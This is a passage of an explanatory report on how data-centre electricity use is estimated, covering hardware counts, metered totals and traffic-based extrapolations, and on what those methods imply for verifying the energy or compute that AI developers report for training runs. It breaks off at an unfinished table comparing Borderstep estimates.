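# Bottom-up and top-down estimates of data-centre energy use, and what they imply for verifying the reported energy of AI training runs

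## What is being estimated, and why energy might check a report of AI training

A data centre is a building or campus that houses servers, storage and network equipment, and the cooling and electrical plant that keeps them running. Data centres consume around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The share is larger in the United States. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres there consumed 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity.

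The 192 figure is an estimate, not a meter reading. *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025) reviewed over 100 publications and found that most governments publish no official statistics on data centres and count their electricity with that of other commercial buildings. Researchers therefore model the total, and published estimates and projections for 2020 range from under 200 TWh to 1,200 TWh.

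The same arithmetic might now also help to check reports of AI training. Developers of the largest AI models may have to tell a regulator how much computation or energy they used to train a model, and the regulator may want a way to check the answer. This report considers what we can learn from past estimates of a whole sector's energy use about checking one developer's figure.

### Power, energy and the system boundary

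Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy. A load of one megawatt (MW) running for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy. A thousand MWh make a gigawatt-hour (GWh), and a thousand GWh make a terawatt-hour (TWh). According to Ostrovsky (2026), *What you need to know about AI energy use*, the average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, so one MWh would last it roughly five weeks.

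News about AI sites usually gives their power, not their energy use. The research group Epoch AI tracks these sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest, Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, at about 1,037 MW of computing hardware, which would use about 9 TWh if it ran at full power all year. Actual energy use depends on how much of the capacity is used and for how long. Smith and colleagues assume that American data centres use on average about half of the grid connection they have requested, and they describe even that fraction as poorly documented. Duration matters just as much as power, because a training run that draws 130 MW for 100 days uses 312 GWh, the same as one that draws 260 MW for 50 days.

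An energy figure also depends on where in the building one measures. AI training runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A server holds several of these along with ordinary processors and memory, and switches connect the servers. The facility uses more power for cooling and loses some in transformers and cabling. For a site full of Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak load, Epoch AI estimates that the servers draw 1.53 times the power of their GPUs, that all the IT equipment draws 1.14 times the power of the servers, and that the whole facility draws 1.4 times the power of the IT equipment. Together, these ratios mean that the facility draws 2.44 times the power of its GPUs, which account for about 41% of the total. A chip-level figure and an electricity bill for the same site could therefore differ by a factor of nearly two and a half and both be correct.

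The last of those factors is a version of power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy divided by the energy of its IT equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* gives an average of 2.5 for 2007 and 1.58 for 2023, with some of Google's American sites at 1.08. PUE is normally an annual average, whereas Epoch's 1.4 is for the moment of highest load, so the two are not interchangeable. PUE also doesn't measure whether the computing was useful, because the energy used by an idle server still counts as IT energy.

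The system boundary of an energy figure is the equipment, activities and time it includes. Many disagreements between published estimates come from differences in this boundary. In *Sources of data center energy estimates*, a 2022 review of 258 estimates, Mytton and Ashtine found that some early studies left out storage and networking, and that later ones differed over whether to include Bitcoin mining in a data centre total.

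### Training, inference and the count of operations

Training sets a model's internal parameters by running the model over large amounts of data. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a request. Both are usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Ostrovsky puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 FLOP and a single chatbot response at around 10^14. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

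A figure for "training energy" also needs a definition of which computation it covers. The run that produces the released model follows a long series of experiments and abandoned attempts. Ostrovsky reports estimates for three developers in which the final run took less than a quarter of the computation used for research and development. Two developers could therefore report figures that differ by a factor of four or more for the same model, if one counts only the final run and the other counts the whole programme. The machines also run inference, and in 2025 Epoch AI judged that AI's power demand was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference.

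Regulators took an interest in training computation because they can know it early. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, that developers can quantify it before the model is in use, and that outsiders can verify it. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations (Fenwick, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*), and a US executive order for a time required reports above 10^26. A 2026 article from the law firm Cravath warns that more efficient training methods may undermine such thresholds.

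Outside verification is the least obvious of the advantages that Heim and Koessler list. Energy is attractive as a check because electricity use leaves a trace beyond the developer's own machines and logs, while the operations performed in training do not.

### The link between electricity and computation

A processor computes by switching transistors, and switching takes energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that because every operation uses energy, total energy limits total work. A meter on the power feed is also separate from the chips, so its reading does not pass through hardware or software that the operator controls. The meters largely exist already, and for this reason *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey of possible monitoring methods, treats facility power readings as a coarse proxy for computing activity.

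Kimpson and colleagues write the power of a machine as energy per operation times the rate of operations, plus everything else. Adding this up over a period, and separating out the facility's overhead as PUE, gives an identity for energy:

$$E_{\text{facility}} = N \times e \times \text{PUE} + E_{\text{other}}$$

An outsider's view of the five terms is very uneven.

- $E_{\text{facility}}$ is all the energy that the site used. A utility meter records it, provided that the power came through the utility. Grok 4 is an awkward case here, since Epoch AI believes that the site where xAI trained it ran mainly on mobile gas turbines at the time.
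- $N$ is the number of operations in the training run. The developer declares it, and no external instrument shows it.
- $e$ is the average IT energy per operation, in joules, with a share of memory and networking included. The power meter gives no separate reading of it.
- PUE is available to anyone who can meter the IT equipment separately. Otherwise an outsider depends on the operator. Google publishes the ratio for the data centres it owns, though not for the ones it leases.
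- $E_{\text{other}}$ covers idle servers, inference, experiments and other customers' work, each with its own cooling. It reaches the outsider only as an unlabelled part of the total.

For Grok 4, for example, Epoch AI multiplied 246 million hours of work on Nvidia's H100 chip by the chip's maximum draw of 700 watts, by 2.03 for the other hardware, by a PUE of 1.2, and by about three quarters because chips in training average less than their maximum. This gives about 310 GWh, or 1.1 × 10^15 joules. Dividing by 5 × 10^26 operations gives 2.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for the whole facility, and about 1.9 for the IT equipment alone. The 2.2 is an estimate rather than a measured constant, because Epoch inferred both the chip-hours and the operations from xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague.

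A checker has to solve the identity for $N$ by subtracting $E_{\text{other}}$ from the metered energy, then dividing by $e$ and PUE. Overestimating $e$ by some factor therefore underestimates $N$ by the same factor. If the metered figure is 310 GWh and the true energy per operation is 1.1 picojoules instead of 2.2, the site performed 10^27 operations rather than 5 × 10^26.

Errors of that size are easy to make because $e$ is not a fixed property of a chip. Kimpson and colleagues say it depends on the values being multiplied, the number format, where in memory the data comes from, and the supply voltage, all of which the operator can change. They cite measurements on an older generation of chip technology that range from 0.03 to 100 picojoules for a single arithmetic step or on-chip memory access. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has also risen by 40% a year, by Epoch AI's estimate,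 so the same electricity can power almost twice as many operations after two years.

A more basic difficulty with $E_{\text{other}}$ is that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study that measures how often a power-based detector would raise a false alarm.

### Three families of estimate

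There are three kinds of estimates of data-centre energy. The first, the bottom-up estimate, multiplies the number of devices by their average power and hours of use, then by PUE. Smith and colleagues start with shipments of servers and chips and assume a lifetime to get the installed base (the number of devices switched on in a given year). They then model each device's power from its rated maximum, its idle draw and its utilization (its average computing load as a share of the maximum). Epoch AI used a much simpler version. It multiplied the rated power of all the AI chips that major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 by 2.5 for overhead and got about 30 gigawatts. This is the power those chips would need if they all ran at their rating, not the power they actually draw. The Grok 4 figure is also bottom-up, but it covers one training run instead of a sector.

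A top-down estimate starts with a total, such as utility sales or a company's accounts, and assigns part of it to data centres or to one activity. Mytton and Ashtine see the use of actual electricity meter readings as its main advantage. These readings make the results accurate, but they don't break the total down by equipment. The method also requires someone to publish the total. Only one of the 46 publications Mytton and Ashtine reviewed took this approach.

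Extrapolation takes a figure from either method and applies a growth rate, often one tied to data traffic. The 1,200 TWh figure for 2020 was an extrapolation made in 2015. A bottom-up study published in 2020 estimated that data centres used 205 TWh in 2018.

The term "top-down" can mislead, because people use it for both of the last two. Kamiya and Coroamă point out that in the wider field of energy modelling, a top-down model derives energy use from indicators such as economic growth, which makes it related to extrapolation rather than metering. They propose dropping the term for data centres and using "aggregated totals" and "temporal proxy extrapolation" instead. *Measuring IT Carbon Footprint*, a 2023 paper, discusses a dispute over the footprint of an hour of streamed video. It describes the contested figures as top-down estimates and recommends replacing them with "more accurate bottom-up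 measurements". It therefore treats measurement as bottom-up, whereas Mytton and Ashtine class electricity metering as top-down.

The top-down estimates of data-centre energy that failed badly were extrapolations, so their failure does not show that a facility's meter is weak evidence or that a count of chips is strong evidence. It is safer to use "top-down" only for estimates that start from an aggregate, "extrapolation" for a projected trend, and "metered total" for an instrument's reading at a defined point. A metered total becomes an estimate once someone decides how much of it belongs to one training run.

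### One developer instead of a sector

A checker can use either of the first two routes to test a single developer's figure, by counting chips and hours and multiplying, or by starting from the facility's meter reading and subtracting whatever was not training. Both routes have the same weaknesses as the sector estimates, which have mostly been problems with data. Mytton and Ashtine found that 43% of the publications they reviewed relied on private market figures from one firm, International Data Corporation, and that 11% of all the sources they traced had broken links.

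Sector estimates can at least be compared with one another. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, observes that estimates of recent American consumption broadly agree. For 2024, the International Energy Agency gives 183 TWh, and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, gives 177 to 192 TWh. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the agency extended the Berkeley laboratory's own method. Still, it is more corroboration than anyone has for a typical training run, for which the only detailed account may be the developer's.

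The larger difference is motive. Estimates of a sector's energy use go wrong because data are missing, but a developer's report may also be wrong on purpose. Kimpson and colleagues build their analysis around this possibility. In their setup, the operator chooses the workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states, and may want to run computation that it does not declare, while the inspector has only the total power. Honest errors can go in either direction, but a developer that wants to stay below a threshold has reason only to underreport, and to do so in whichever term is hardest to check. For example, it could give an accurate chip count and electricity bill but report a month of training as inference.

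## Estimates built from counts of hardware

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government laboratory, maintains the bottom-up model of the country's data centres that produced the 192 TWh estimate for 2024. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), written at the request of Congress, describes the method in full. Smith and colleagues updated the inputs in June 2026. Mytton considers the model the best technical baseline for American demand, but still a proxy that is sensitive to chip shipments and to assumptions about how operators run their machines.

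A checker who counted the chips at one developer's site would follow the same steps, so it matters where each number comes from. With $IB_i$ as the installed base of equipment category $i$, $P_{\text{avg},i}$ as the average power of one device and 8,760 hours in a year, LBNL calculates the total for each type of data centre, which has its own PUE, as:

$$E_{\text{total}} = \text{PUE} \times 8760 \times \sum_i IB_i \times P_{\text{avg},i}$$

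### From shipments to an installed base

The model starts with the number of servers and AI chips that manufacturers ship to American data centres each year. LBNL buys these figures from International Data Corporation (IDC), the market-research firm that many earlier estimates relied on, and compares them with figures from another firm, Omdia. According to IDC, manufacturers shipped 5.9 million servers and just over seven million AI chips in 2024. About 73% of the chips were GPUs, and the rest were custom chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

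LBNL calculates power per server, so it next assigns the chips to servers. It uses Omdia's data on server models to divide the GPUs among servers that hold two, four or eight of them, and assumes an average of six custom chips per server before 2026. It counts a rack with 72 GPUs as 18 servers with four GPUs each. This gives a little over 1.5 million new servers with AI chips in 2024.

To get from shipments to the machines running in a given year, LBNL assumes that every server works for a fixed number of years, $L$, and then leaves service. If $S_t$ is the number of servers that manufacturers ship in year $t$, then:

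$$IB_t = IB_{t-1} + S_t - S_{t-L}$$

LBNL assumes that servers with AI chips last five years, so the installed base of these servers in 2030 consists of those shipped from 2026 to 2030. For 2024, the calculation gives 30.9 million servers of all kinds, including 4.2 million with AI chips.

Nobody observes the retirements. The assumed lifetime of five years matches the typical lifetimes that IDC and Omdia report, but the evidence on individual machines conflicts. Smith and colleagues cite claims that some AI chips last only one to three years, and a statement by Google that eight-year-old versions of its custom chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), are still fully in use. Both could be true of some machines, but they are weak evidence about the average lifetime.

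### How analysts count chips

The shipment figures are partly estimates. According to Smith and colleagues, market analysts collect production figures from server makers and data from chip foundries and memory suppliers. The analysts also estimate the total revenue from AI chips and convert it to units, using a modelled average price and an assumed mix of products.

IDC and Omdia sell their data, so outsiders cannot easily examine that conversion. Epoch AI publishes a similar one with its code and explains the steps in its *Methodology*. For Nvidia, it takes the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip generations using remarks in earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated price. For the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 each, so the same revenue corresponds to 27% more chips at the lowest price than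 at the highest.

Nvidia's chief executive has disclosed that, by October 2025, the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell, but only 2% too low for the two together. The Hopper figure is the weaker test, because Epoch AI took the disclosure into account when it set the model's prices for that generation. One explanation Epoch AI offers for the Blackwell shortfall is that it credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Errors of that sort largely offset each other in a national estimate that covers both generations, but would not in an estimate for a site that holds only one.

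Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* gives its Nvidia figures the highest confidence and its figures for Trainium, Amazon's custom chip, the lowest. Sales of custom chips are harder to estimate because their makers usually report revenue for all customers together, and the companies that deploy the chips rarely publish numbers. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI first estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which supplies them. It then divides that amount by an estimated price per chip, based on its estimates of the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin.

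IDC provides only worldwide totals for custom chips, so LBNL counts all of them as installed in the United States, although Google rents out TPUs in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. This inflates the American total by an amount that nobody has measured. Omdia forecasts many more custom chips than IDC does, which suggests the total could instead be too low, but Omdia may be including chips unrelated to AI.

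### From rated power to average power

LBNL next assigns each server a power draw. It starts with rated power, which it takes from Nvidia's specification sheets and, for servers with AMD, Amazon or Google chips, from Omdia's estimates. Rated power is generally the sum of the maximum draws of all a server's components. Engineers need this figure to design the electrical supply, but Shehabi and colleagues point out that servers rarely if ever reach it, because every component would have to peak at the same moment.

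LBNL therefore works with two lower figures. Operating power is what the server draws during typical work, and idle power is what it draws when it is on but has nothing to compute. The average over a year depends on how the server divides its time between them:

$$P_{\text{avg}} = P_{\text{operating}} \times U + P_{\text{idle}} \times (1 - U)$$

$U$ is the utilization. Shehabi and colleagues think this two-state model fits training servers reasonably well, because they are either training or idle. For a server whose load varies through the day, the formula interpolates linearly between idle and operating power.

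Take a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which has a rated power of 10.2 kW. Suppose that it operates at 76% of its rating, the level that Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, give for computationally intensive training, and that it idles at 20%. Operating power is then 7.75 kW and idle power 2.04 kW. At 80% utilization, LBNL's figure for training, the server averages

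$$7.75 \times 0.8 + 2.04 \times 0.2 \approx 6.6 \text{ kW}$$

It averages about 3.2 kW at 20% utilization, LBNL's figure for inference in 2030. The table converts these power figures to annual energy using LBNL's PUE of 1.145 for facilities that serve AI equipment.

| Assumption about the same server | Average power | Facility energy per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power all year | 10.2 kW | 102 MWh |
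| Training: 80% utilization, idle at 20% of rating | 6.6 kW | 66 MWh |
| Inference: 20% utilization, idle at 20% of rating | 3.2 kW | 32 MWh |
| Inference: 30% utilization, idle at 30% of rating | 4.5 kW | 45 MWh |

Multiplying rated power by the hours in a year overstates the training server's energy use by more than half and the inference server's by a factor of three.

The evidence for these percentages is of very mixed quality. The one for operating power is supported by measurements. For LBNL, Shehabi and colleagues chose 70%, slightly below the 76% in the example, because some real workloads will not use the hardware as fully as the tests did. That would lower the training server's operating power to 6.1 kW.

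The idle figure also comes from a measurement, but of one machine. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) records 1.86 kW for an idle eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. This is 18% of the server's rated power, which LBNL rounds up to 20%. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that commercial operators who want fast responses may change the power settings to keep servers in a more active state. They thought idle power could then reach 50% of the rating. A hardware architect at a large chip company confirmed the 20% figure, but not what customers do with the machines after installation.

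The disagreement over idle power hardly matters for the training server in the example, because idling accounts for only about 6% of its energy use. For the inference server, idling accounts for half. If idle power were 50% of the rating, that server would average 5.6 kW instead of 3.2 kW.

Utilization has the weakest support. The 80% figure for training comes from conversations with industry experts, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that there was "little-to-no measured data" to verify it. For inference, LBNL assumes that utilization is about the same as in ordinary corporate data centres, because several experts said that operators install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many underused the rest of the day. It found no data to confirm this.

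LBNL also uses information from Omdia to split AI server power by type of work, assigning about 35% to training in 2024 and about 20% in 2030. These weights imply an average AI server utilization of roughly 32% in 2030, a figure that combines two expert judgements with a market analyst's estimate of the split.

### Storage, networking and cooling

LBNL's estimates for the remaining equipment are rougher. IDC reports storage shipments in terabytes, so LBNL estimates the number of drives by dividing by an assumed capacity per drive. It then allows about 6.4 to 7 watts for each recent hard disk and 11 watts for each recent flash drive. For ordinary network switches, it multiplies the number of ports by a wattage per port. For InfiniBand switches, which connect servers in AI clusters, it assumes 700 watts each. That figure is the rated power of a 64-port unit, although LBNL avoids using rated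 power for servers.

This makes little difference nationally, because networking used only 4.5% of data-centre electricity in 2024. Smith and colleagues also found that storage and networking had very similar shares in their model and Omdia's. But a large AI cluster needs a lot of networking, so the national share would be a poor guide to the share in any particular cluster.

Shehabi and colleagues estimated PUE by simulating 18 combinations of site type and cooling system, each under 50 sets of operating conditions, with weather data from 965 stations across the country. They then adjusted the results to fall within the range that the industry reports. They assumed that cooling systems work as designed, though they say this is rarely the case. In their example, some air-conditioning units add moisture to a room while others in the same room remove it.

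The PUE of 1.145 for AI facilities is therefore a modelled national average, well below the 1.45 for all American data centres in 2024. In a building with a PUE of 1.45, the example training server would account for 84 MWh a year instead of 66.

### Which inputs move the 2030 total

Smith and colleagues tested the model by changing a few inputs and recalculating American data-centre use in 2030. Their reference case is 649 TWh.

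| Change from the reference case | Total in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh | −10.8% |
| 15% more custom chips | 664 TWh | +2.4% |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 TWh | −9.1% |
| AI servers idle at 30% of rating instead of 20%, and inference utilization is 30% instead of 20% | 782 TWh | +20.6% |
| All low values together | 521 TWh | −19.6% |
| All high values together | 843 TWh | +29.9% |

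The two combined runs also vary the training utilization between 75% and 85%, and the high run extends the lifetime to five and a half years. Smith and colleagues describe them as a stress test, because the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

Cutting the number of AI chips by 15% reduces the total by less than 15% because conventional servers, storage and their cooling are unaffected. A shorter lifetime removes the oldest year of servers, which is also the smallest because shipments are growing quickly. The number of AI servers therefore falls by only about a sixth, from nearly 19 million to 16 million.

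The run with higher idle power and utilization changes the estimate most, even though its installed equipment is identical to that in the reference case. Someone who knew the exact number and model of every server in the United States could therefore still be wrong by a fifth about their energy use if they misjudged how hard the inference servers work and how much power they draw when idle.

The runs probably understate the uncertainty somewhat. Smith and colleagues left operating power and PUE out of the uncertainty analysis, saying they have reliable measured or simulated data for both. This seems reasonable for operating power, but less so for a PUE that assumes the cooling works as intended. They varied training utilization by only five percentage points either way, although almost nobody has measured it.

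LBNL's assumption of 80% utilization matters much more for estimating a training site's energy use than for the national estimate. Changing it to 75% or 85% changes the example server's energy use by about 4%. Training accounts for only about a fifth of AI server power in the 2030 case, so the national total changes by less than 1%. At a site that only trains models, the full 4% would apply. If the true utilization there were 50%, the server would average 4.9 kW, 26% less than under LBNL's assumption.

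### Counting the chips at one site

An inspector who can count the hardware in a data centre removes much of the uncertainty in LBNL's model. The count replaces estimates based on shipments, revenue, chip prices and the share of custom chips that went abroad, and it makes an assumed machine lifetime unnecessary. The inspector can also count the chips in each server, the drives and the switches, and look up each server's rated power. These inputs are then exact, provided that the inspector has access to every room and the operator doesn't add or remove machines between visits.

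The count does not reveal operating power, idle power or utilization, which depend on what the operator runs and how the servers are set up. PUE also remains an assumption until someone meters the IT equipment separately. Nor does a count show how the site divided its time between training and inference. For these inputs, LBNL has a handful of measurements, a simulation and expert opinion. A national average of 80% might be about right even if few sites were close to it, but someone checking a single site cannot rely on high and low values to cancel out.

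Suppose an inspector counts 100,000 H100 GPUs in 12,500 servers of the kind in the example. Over a year, the facility would use about 256 GWh if the servers only idled and about 970 GWh if they ran without a break. A report outside that range would be hard to believe, so the count is useful for catching extreme claims.

A hardware count is little help in checking a reported figure that falls between the upper and lower limits. The site would use about 830 GWh at 80% utilization and about 400 GWh at 20%. That difference of 430 GWh is larger than the 310 GWh that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4's entire training run.

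Mytton argues that a large training run is relatively easy to model because it consists of many GPUs working hard in one place. Indeed, if the inspector knew that all 12,500 servers had been training throughout the year, a utilization between 75% and 85% might be a fair assumption, and the estimate would narrow to roughly 790 to 860 GWh. But the inspector would need evidence of this beyond the number of chips. A developer that had used 830 GWh and reported 400 GWh could say that the servers had mostly been waiting for inference requests, and the chip count would be consistent with that explanation.

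Estimates that start from the building's capacity, as an outsider's might have to, are even less reliable. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) considers estimates in which the servers of very large data centres run at full power for 48.8% of hours and at 34.2% of full power for the rest, an average of 66%. Designers leave headroom above the expected load, so applying that percentage to the capacity of the whole site can overstate its load. The paper cites separate modelling by Newkirk and colleagues in which the overstatement is about 9 to 18 percentage points. The paper's own central assumption is 58%. For a site with 100 MW of capacity, the two percentages give average loads of 66 MW and 58 MW, and neither shows what the servers were doing.

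## Estimates built from totals and trends, and the 2020 correction

A detailed count of the world's servers takes so much data and time that analysts produce one only every few years. Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, explain that others filled the gaps with extrapolations based on internet traffic or investment in data centres. These extrapolations produced the most alarming forecasts of the 2010s, which a new count in 2020 suggested were far too high.

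### How scaling with traffic works

The best-known example is *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* by Andrae and Edler (2015), two employees of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. It projected the electricity use of phones, televisions, networks and data centres to 2030. For data centres, they started with traffic, meaning all data moving within data centres, between them, and to their users. They estimated this at 1,400 exabytes in 2010 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and multiplied it by about 0.14 TWh per exabyte to get 196 TWh.

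Each later year follows from the one before. With $T_t$ as the traffic in year $t$ and $g$ as the yearly reduction in energy per exabyte, their formula is:

$$E_t = E_{t-1} \times \frac{T_t}{T_{t-1}} \times (1 - g)$$

They ran three cases, with different traffic growth and different values of $g$ up to 2021. From 2022 they set $g$ to 5% in all three.

| Case | $g$ to 2021 | Traffic in 2030 | Energy in 2010 | Energy in 2020 | Energy in 2030 |
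|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 15% | 80,000 EB | 189 TWh | 345 TWh | 1,137 TWh |
| Expected | 10% | 107,000 EB | 196 TWh | 660 TWh | 2,967 TWh |
| Worst | 5% | 156,000 EB | 199 TWh | 1,200 TWh | 7,933 TWh |

The whole projection comes down to two compound rates. In the expected case, traffic grows 76-fold in twenty years. Energy per exabyte falls by 10% a year for eleven years and by 5% a year for nine, which leaves it at 19.8% of its 2010 level. The total for 2030 is therefore

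$$196 \times 76.4 \times 0.198 \approx 2{,}965 \text{ TWh}$$

or the published figure to within rounding. Small changes in $g$ matter a great deal over twenty years. A steady reduction of 19.5% a year would have kept energy use flat despite the same growth in traffic. The slowdown after 2021 matters too, because with 10% throughout, the total for 2030 would be about 1,820 TWh. Andrae and Edler expected progress in chips to slow, but Mytton and Ashtine point out that they did not explain why they chose 5%, and that their sources for the slowdown were online magazine articles.

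Andrae and Edler called their worst case "exorbitant" and thought that economics would probably prevent it, but others repeated the numbers without that caution. According to Kamiya and Coroamă, the paper had nearly 1,500 citations by February 2025, and a 2018 *Nature* news feature that repeated its results had over 1,000. The worst case was also the source of a claim that data centres could use 51% of the world's electricity by 2030. In the original paper, the 51% covers all communication technology, including televisions and the manufacture of devices. Even Mytton and Ashtine apply the figure to data centres in their introduction.

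Later estimates used the same method. Mytton and Ashtine trace the link between traffic and energy from a 2013 model by Corcoran and Andrae, through Andrae and Edler, to a 2019 report by the Shift Project, a French think tank. The Shift Project then used the model to estimate emissions from streaming video and made errors of its own, including confusing bytes with bits, which multiplied one input by eight. Newspapers reported that watching half an hour of Netflix emitted as much carbon dioxide as driving almost four miles. Masanet and Lei found that, for this to be true, the data centres that serve Netflix would have to use about 370 TWh a year, 1.8 times their estimate for all the data centres in the world.

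### Why traffic was a poor guide

Kamiya and Coroamă argue that a data centre's energy use depends mostly on how much its servers compute and how much data it stores, neither of which is closely related to traffic. Sending a stored film moves several gigabytes but takes little computing, while a scientific simulation can occupy a server for days and produce only a short table.

The relationship between traffic and electricity use is weak even for networks, which exist only to carry traffic. Ericsson's *Global electricity usage of ICT network operators*, which draws on data from ten operators in thirty countries, found that traffic had grown far more than the networks' electricity use. Mytton and Ashtine cite the sudden move to home working in 2020 as a natural test. Traffic jumped, but operators such as Telefónica reported no matching rise in their networks' energy use. Network equipment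 draws most of its power whether or not it is busy, so this is better evidence about short-term changes than about a decade of growth. Still, it is some evidence against a model in which energy use rises in proportion to traffic.

Energy per gigabyte also depends heavily on the system boundary. Kamiya and Coroamă compare two early estimates of the electricity needed to send a gigabyte across the internet, 136 kWh and 0.0064 kWh, which differ by a factor of about 20,000. They attribute a factor of ten to efficiency gains in the seven years between the estimates, and the remaining factor of about 2,000 to differences in method, including what each study counted as part of the internet.

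### The 2020 recount

*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020), published in *Science*, replaced the extrapolations with a new hardware count. Several of its five authors had built the Berkeley laboratory's model of American data centres, and the paper extended that approach to the world, with separate assumptions for each type of data centre and a PUE for each region. It estimated that data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, or about 1% of the world's electricity.

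Masanet and Lei set that change beside the growth in what data centres did over the same eight years.

| Quantity | Change, 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Storage capacity | 25-fold |
| Internet traffic | more than 10-fold |
| Compute instances | more than 6-fold |
| Energy used by data centres | up 6% |

A compute instance is roughly one application's share of a server, so the number of instances measures how much work the world's servers hosted. If instances grew sixfold and energy by 6%, energy per instance fell by about 82%, or nearly 20% a year.

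It helps to split energy per instance into parts. With $I$ as the number of instances, $S$ as the number of servers and $E_{\text{IT}}$ as the energy of the IT equipment:

$$\frac{E}{I} = \frac{S}{I} \times \frac{E_{\text{IT}}}{S} \times \text{PUE}$$

Masanet and Lei give three reasons for the fall, and they fit this equation fairly well.

Virtualization, which is software that lets one server run many applications as if each had its own machine, reduced the first term. It saves energy because an idle server still draws a good deal of power. Suppose a server draws 100 watts when idle and 200 watts when busy. Ten servers that are each busy 10% of the time draw an average of 1,100 watts in total. Two servers that are each busy half the time can do the same work on an average of 300 watts.

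Better servers and drives reduced the energy needed for a given amount of computing or storage. Some of this gain appears in the first term instead of the second, because a faster server can host more applications even if its power draw doesn't fall.

The last reason is that most instances moved to very large "hyperscale" data centres, run by companies such as Google and Amazon. These have far more efficient cooling, so the move reduced PUE. But lower PUE cannot account for most of the fall in energy per instance, which fell by a factor of at least 5.7. Even a drop in PUE from 2.5, the industry average in 2007, to the 1.08 of Google's best sites would cut energy by a factor of only 2.3. The rest must come from the IT equipment and how operators used it.

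The extrapolations underestimated these gains. Andrae and Edler assumed efficiency gains of 5% to 15% a year. Dividing the energy in the 2020 recount by internet traffic shows energy per unit of traffic falling by about 24% a year. The comparison is rough, because internet traffic is a narrower measure than the one Andrae and Edler used, but the difference is large. After eight years, a 10% annual reduction leaves energy per unit at 43% of its starting level, and a 24% reduction leaves it at 11%.

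### How solid the published figures are

In a review published two years later, Mytton and Ashtine traced 676 links between the 258 estimates and their sources. Only 31% of the sources were peer-reviewed, and 38% were reports without peer review, some of which the researchers making the estimates had published themselves. For equipment figures, 43% of publications relied on IDC, and 30% relied on the network company Cisco, mainly for traffic. Cisco tends to redirect links for its old reports to the latest edition, so readers often cannot find the figures that an estimate used. Of the sources, 11% had broken links and another 10% had citations too vague to locate.

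Estimates are also less independent than they look, because they rely on the same few data suppliers. Mytton and Ashtine cite three highly cited papers, from 2014, 2016 and 2018. Each later paper cites the one before, and all three use IDC's figures. If IDC had miscounted servers, all three would probably have been wrong in the same direction, and comparing them would not have revealed the error.

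Of the 258 estimates, 179 were global. Those for 2010 are fairly close together, partly because extrapolations usually start from a hardware count. For 2020, the highest is about six times the lowest. For 2030, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics reports a range of 146 to 1,929 TWh, excluding five estimates above 2,000 TWh, the highest being 8,253 TWh.

In a later review, Kamiya and Coroamă sorted estimates for 2023 by method. Extrapolations ranged from under 200 to about 2,000 TWh and averaged 790. Hardware counts ranged from 210 to 500 TWh and averaged 390. They also rated the quality of each study, and all seven of the lowest-rated studies were extrapolations. The ratings are weaker evidence than the spread, because they partly depended on the choice of method.

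The comparison is also somewhat unfair to extrapolation, because extrapolations mostly estimate future energy use, which is harder than estimating the past use that hardware counts mostly cover. Projections from hardware counts have also been wrong. In 2007 the Berkeley laboratory projected that American data centres would use 107 TWh in 2011 if efficiency kept improving at its existing rate. Jonathan Koomey, who later co-wrote the 2020 recount, estimated that they used only 67 to 86 TWh in 2010.

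### A second hardware count with a much higher total

The level of energy use remained uncertain after the 2020 recount. In *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates*, Mytton regarded only two global estimates as credible at the time: the recount and one by Ralph Hintemann of the Borderstep Institute in Berlin. Hintemann also counts hardware, but his estimate was about twice as high, at 400 TWh.

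Mytton attributes the difference mainly to cryptocurrency mining and to assumptions about how much work had moved from old data centres to the cloud. Mining uses large numbers of computers to earn digital currency such as Bitcoin. Borderstep included it, but Masanet and colleagues did not. Kamiya and Coroamă list the Borderstep figures with and without mining, which shows how much it adds to the estimates.

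| Estimate | 2010 | 2018 without mining | 2018 with mining |
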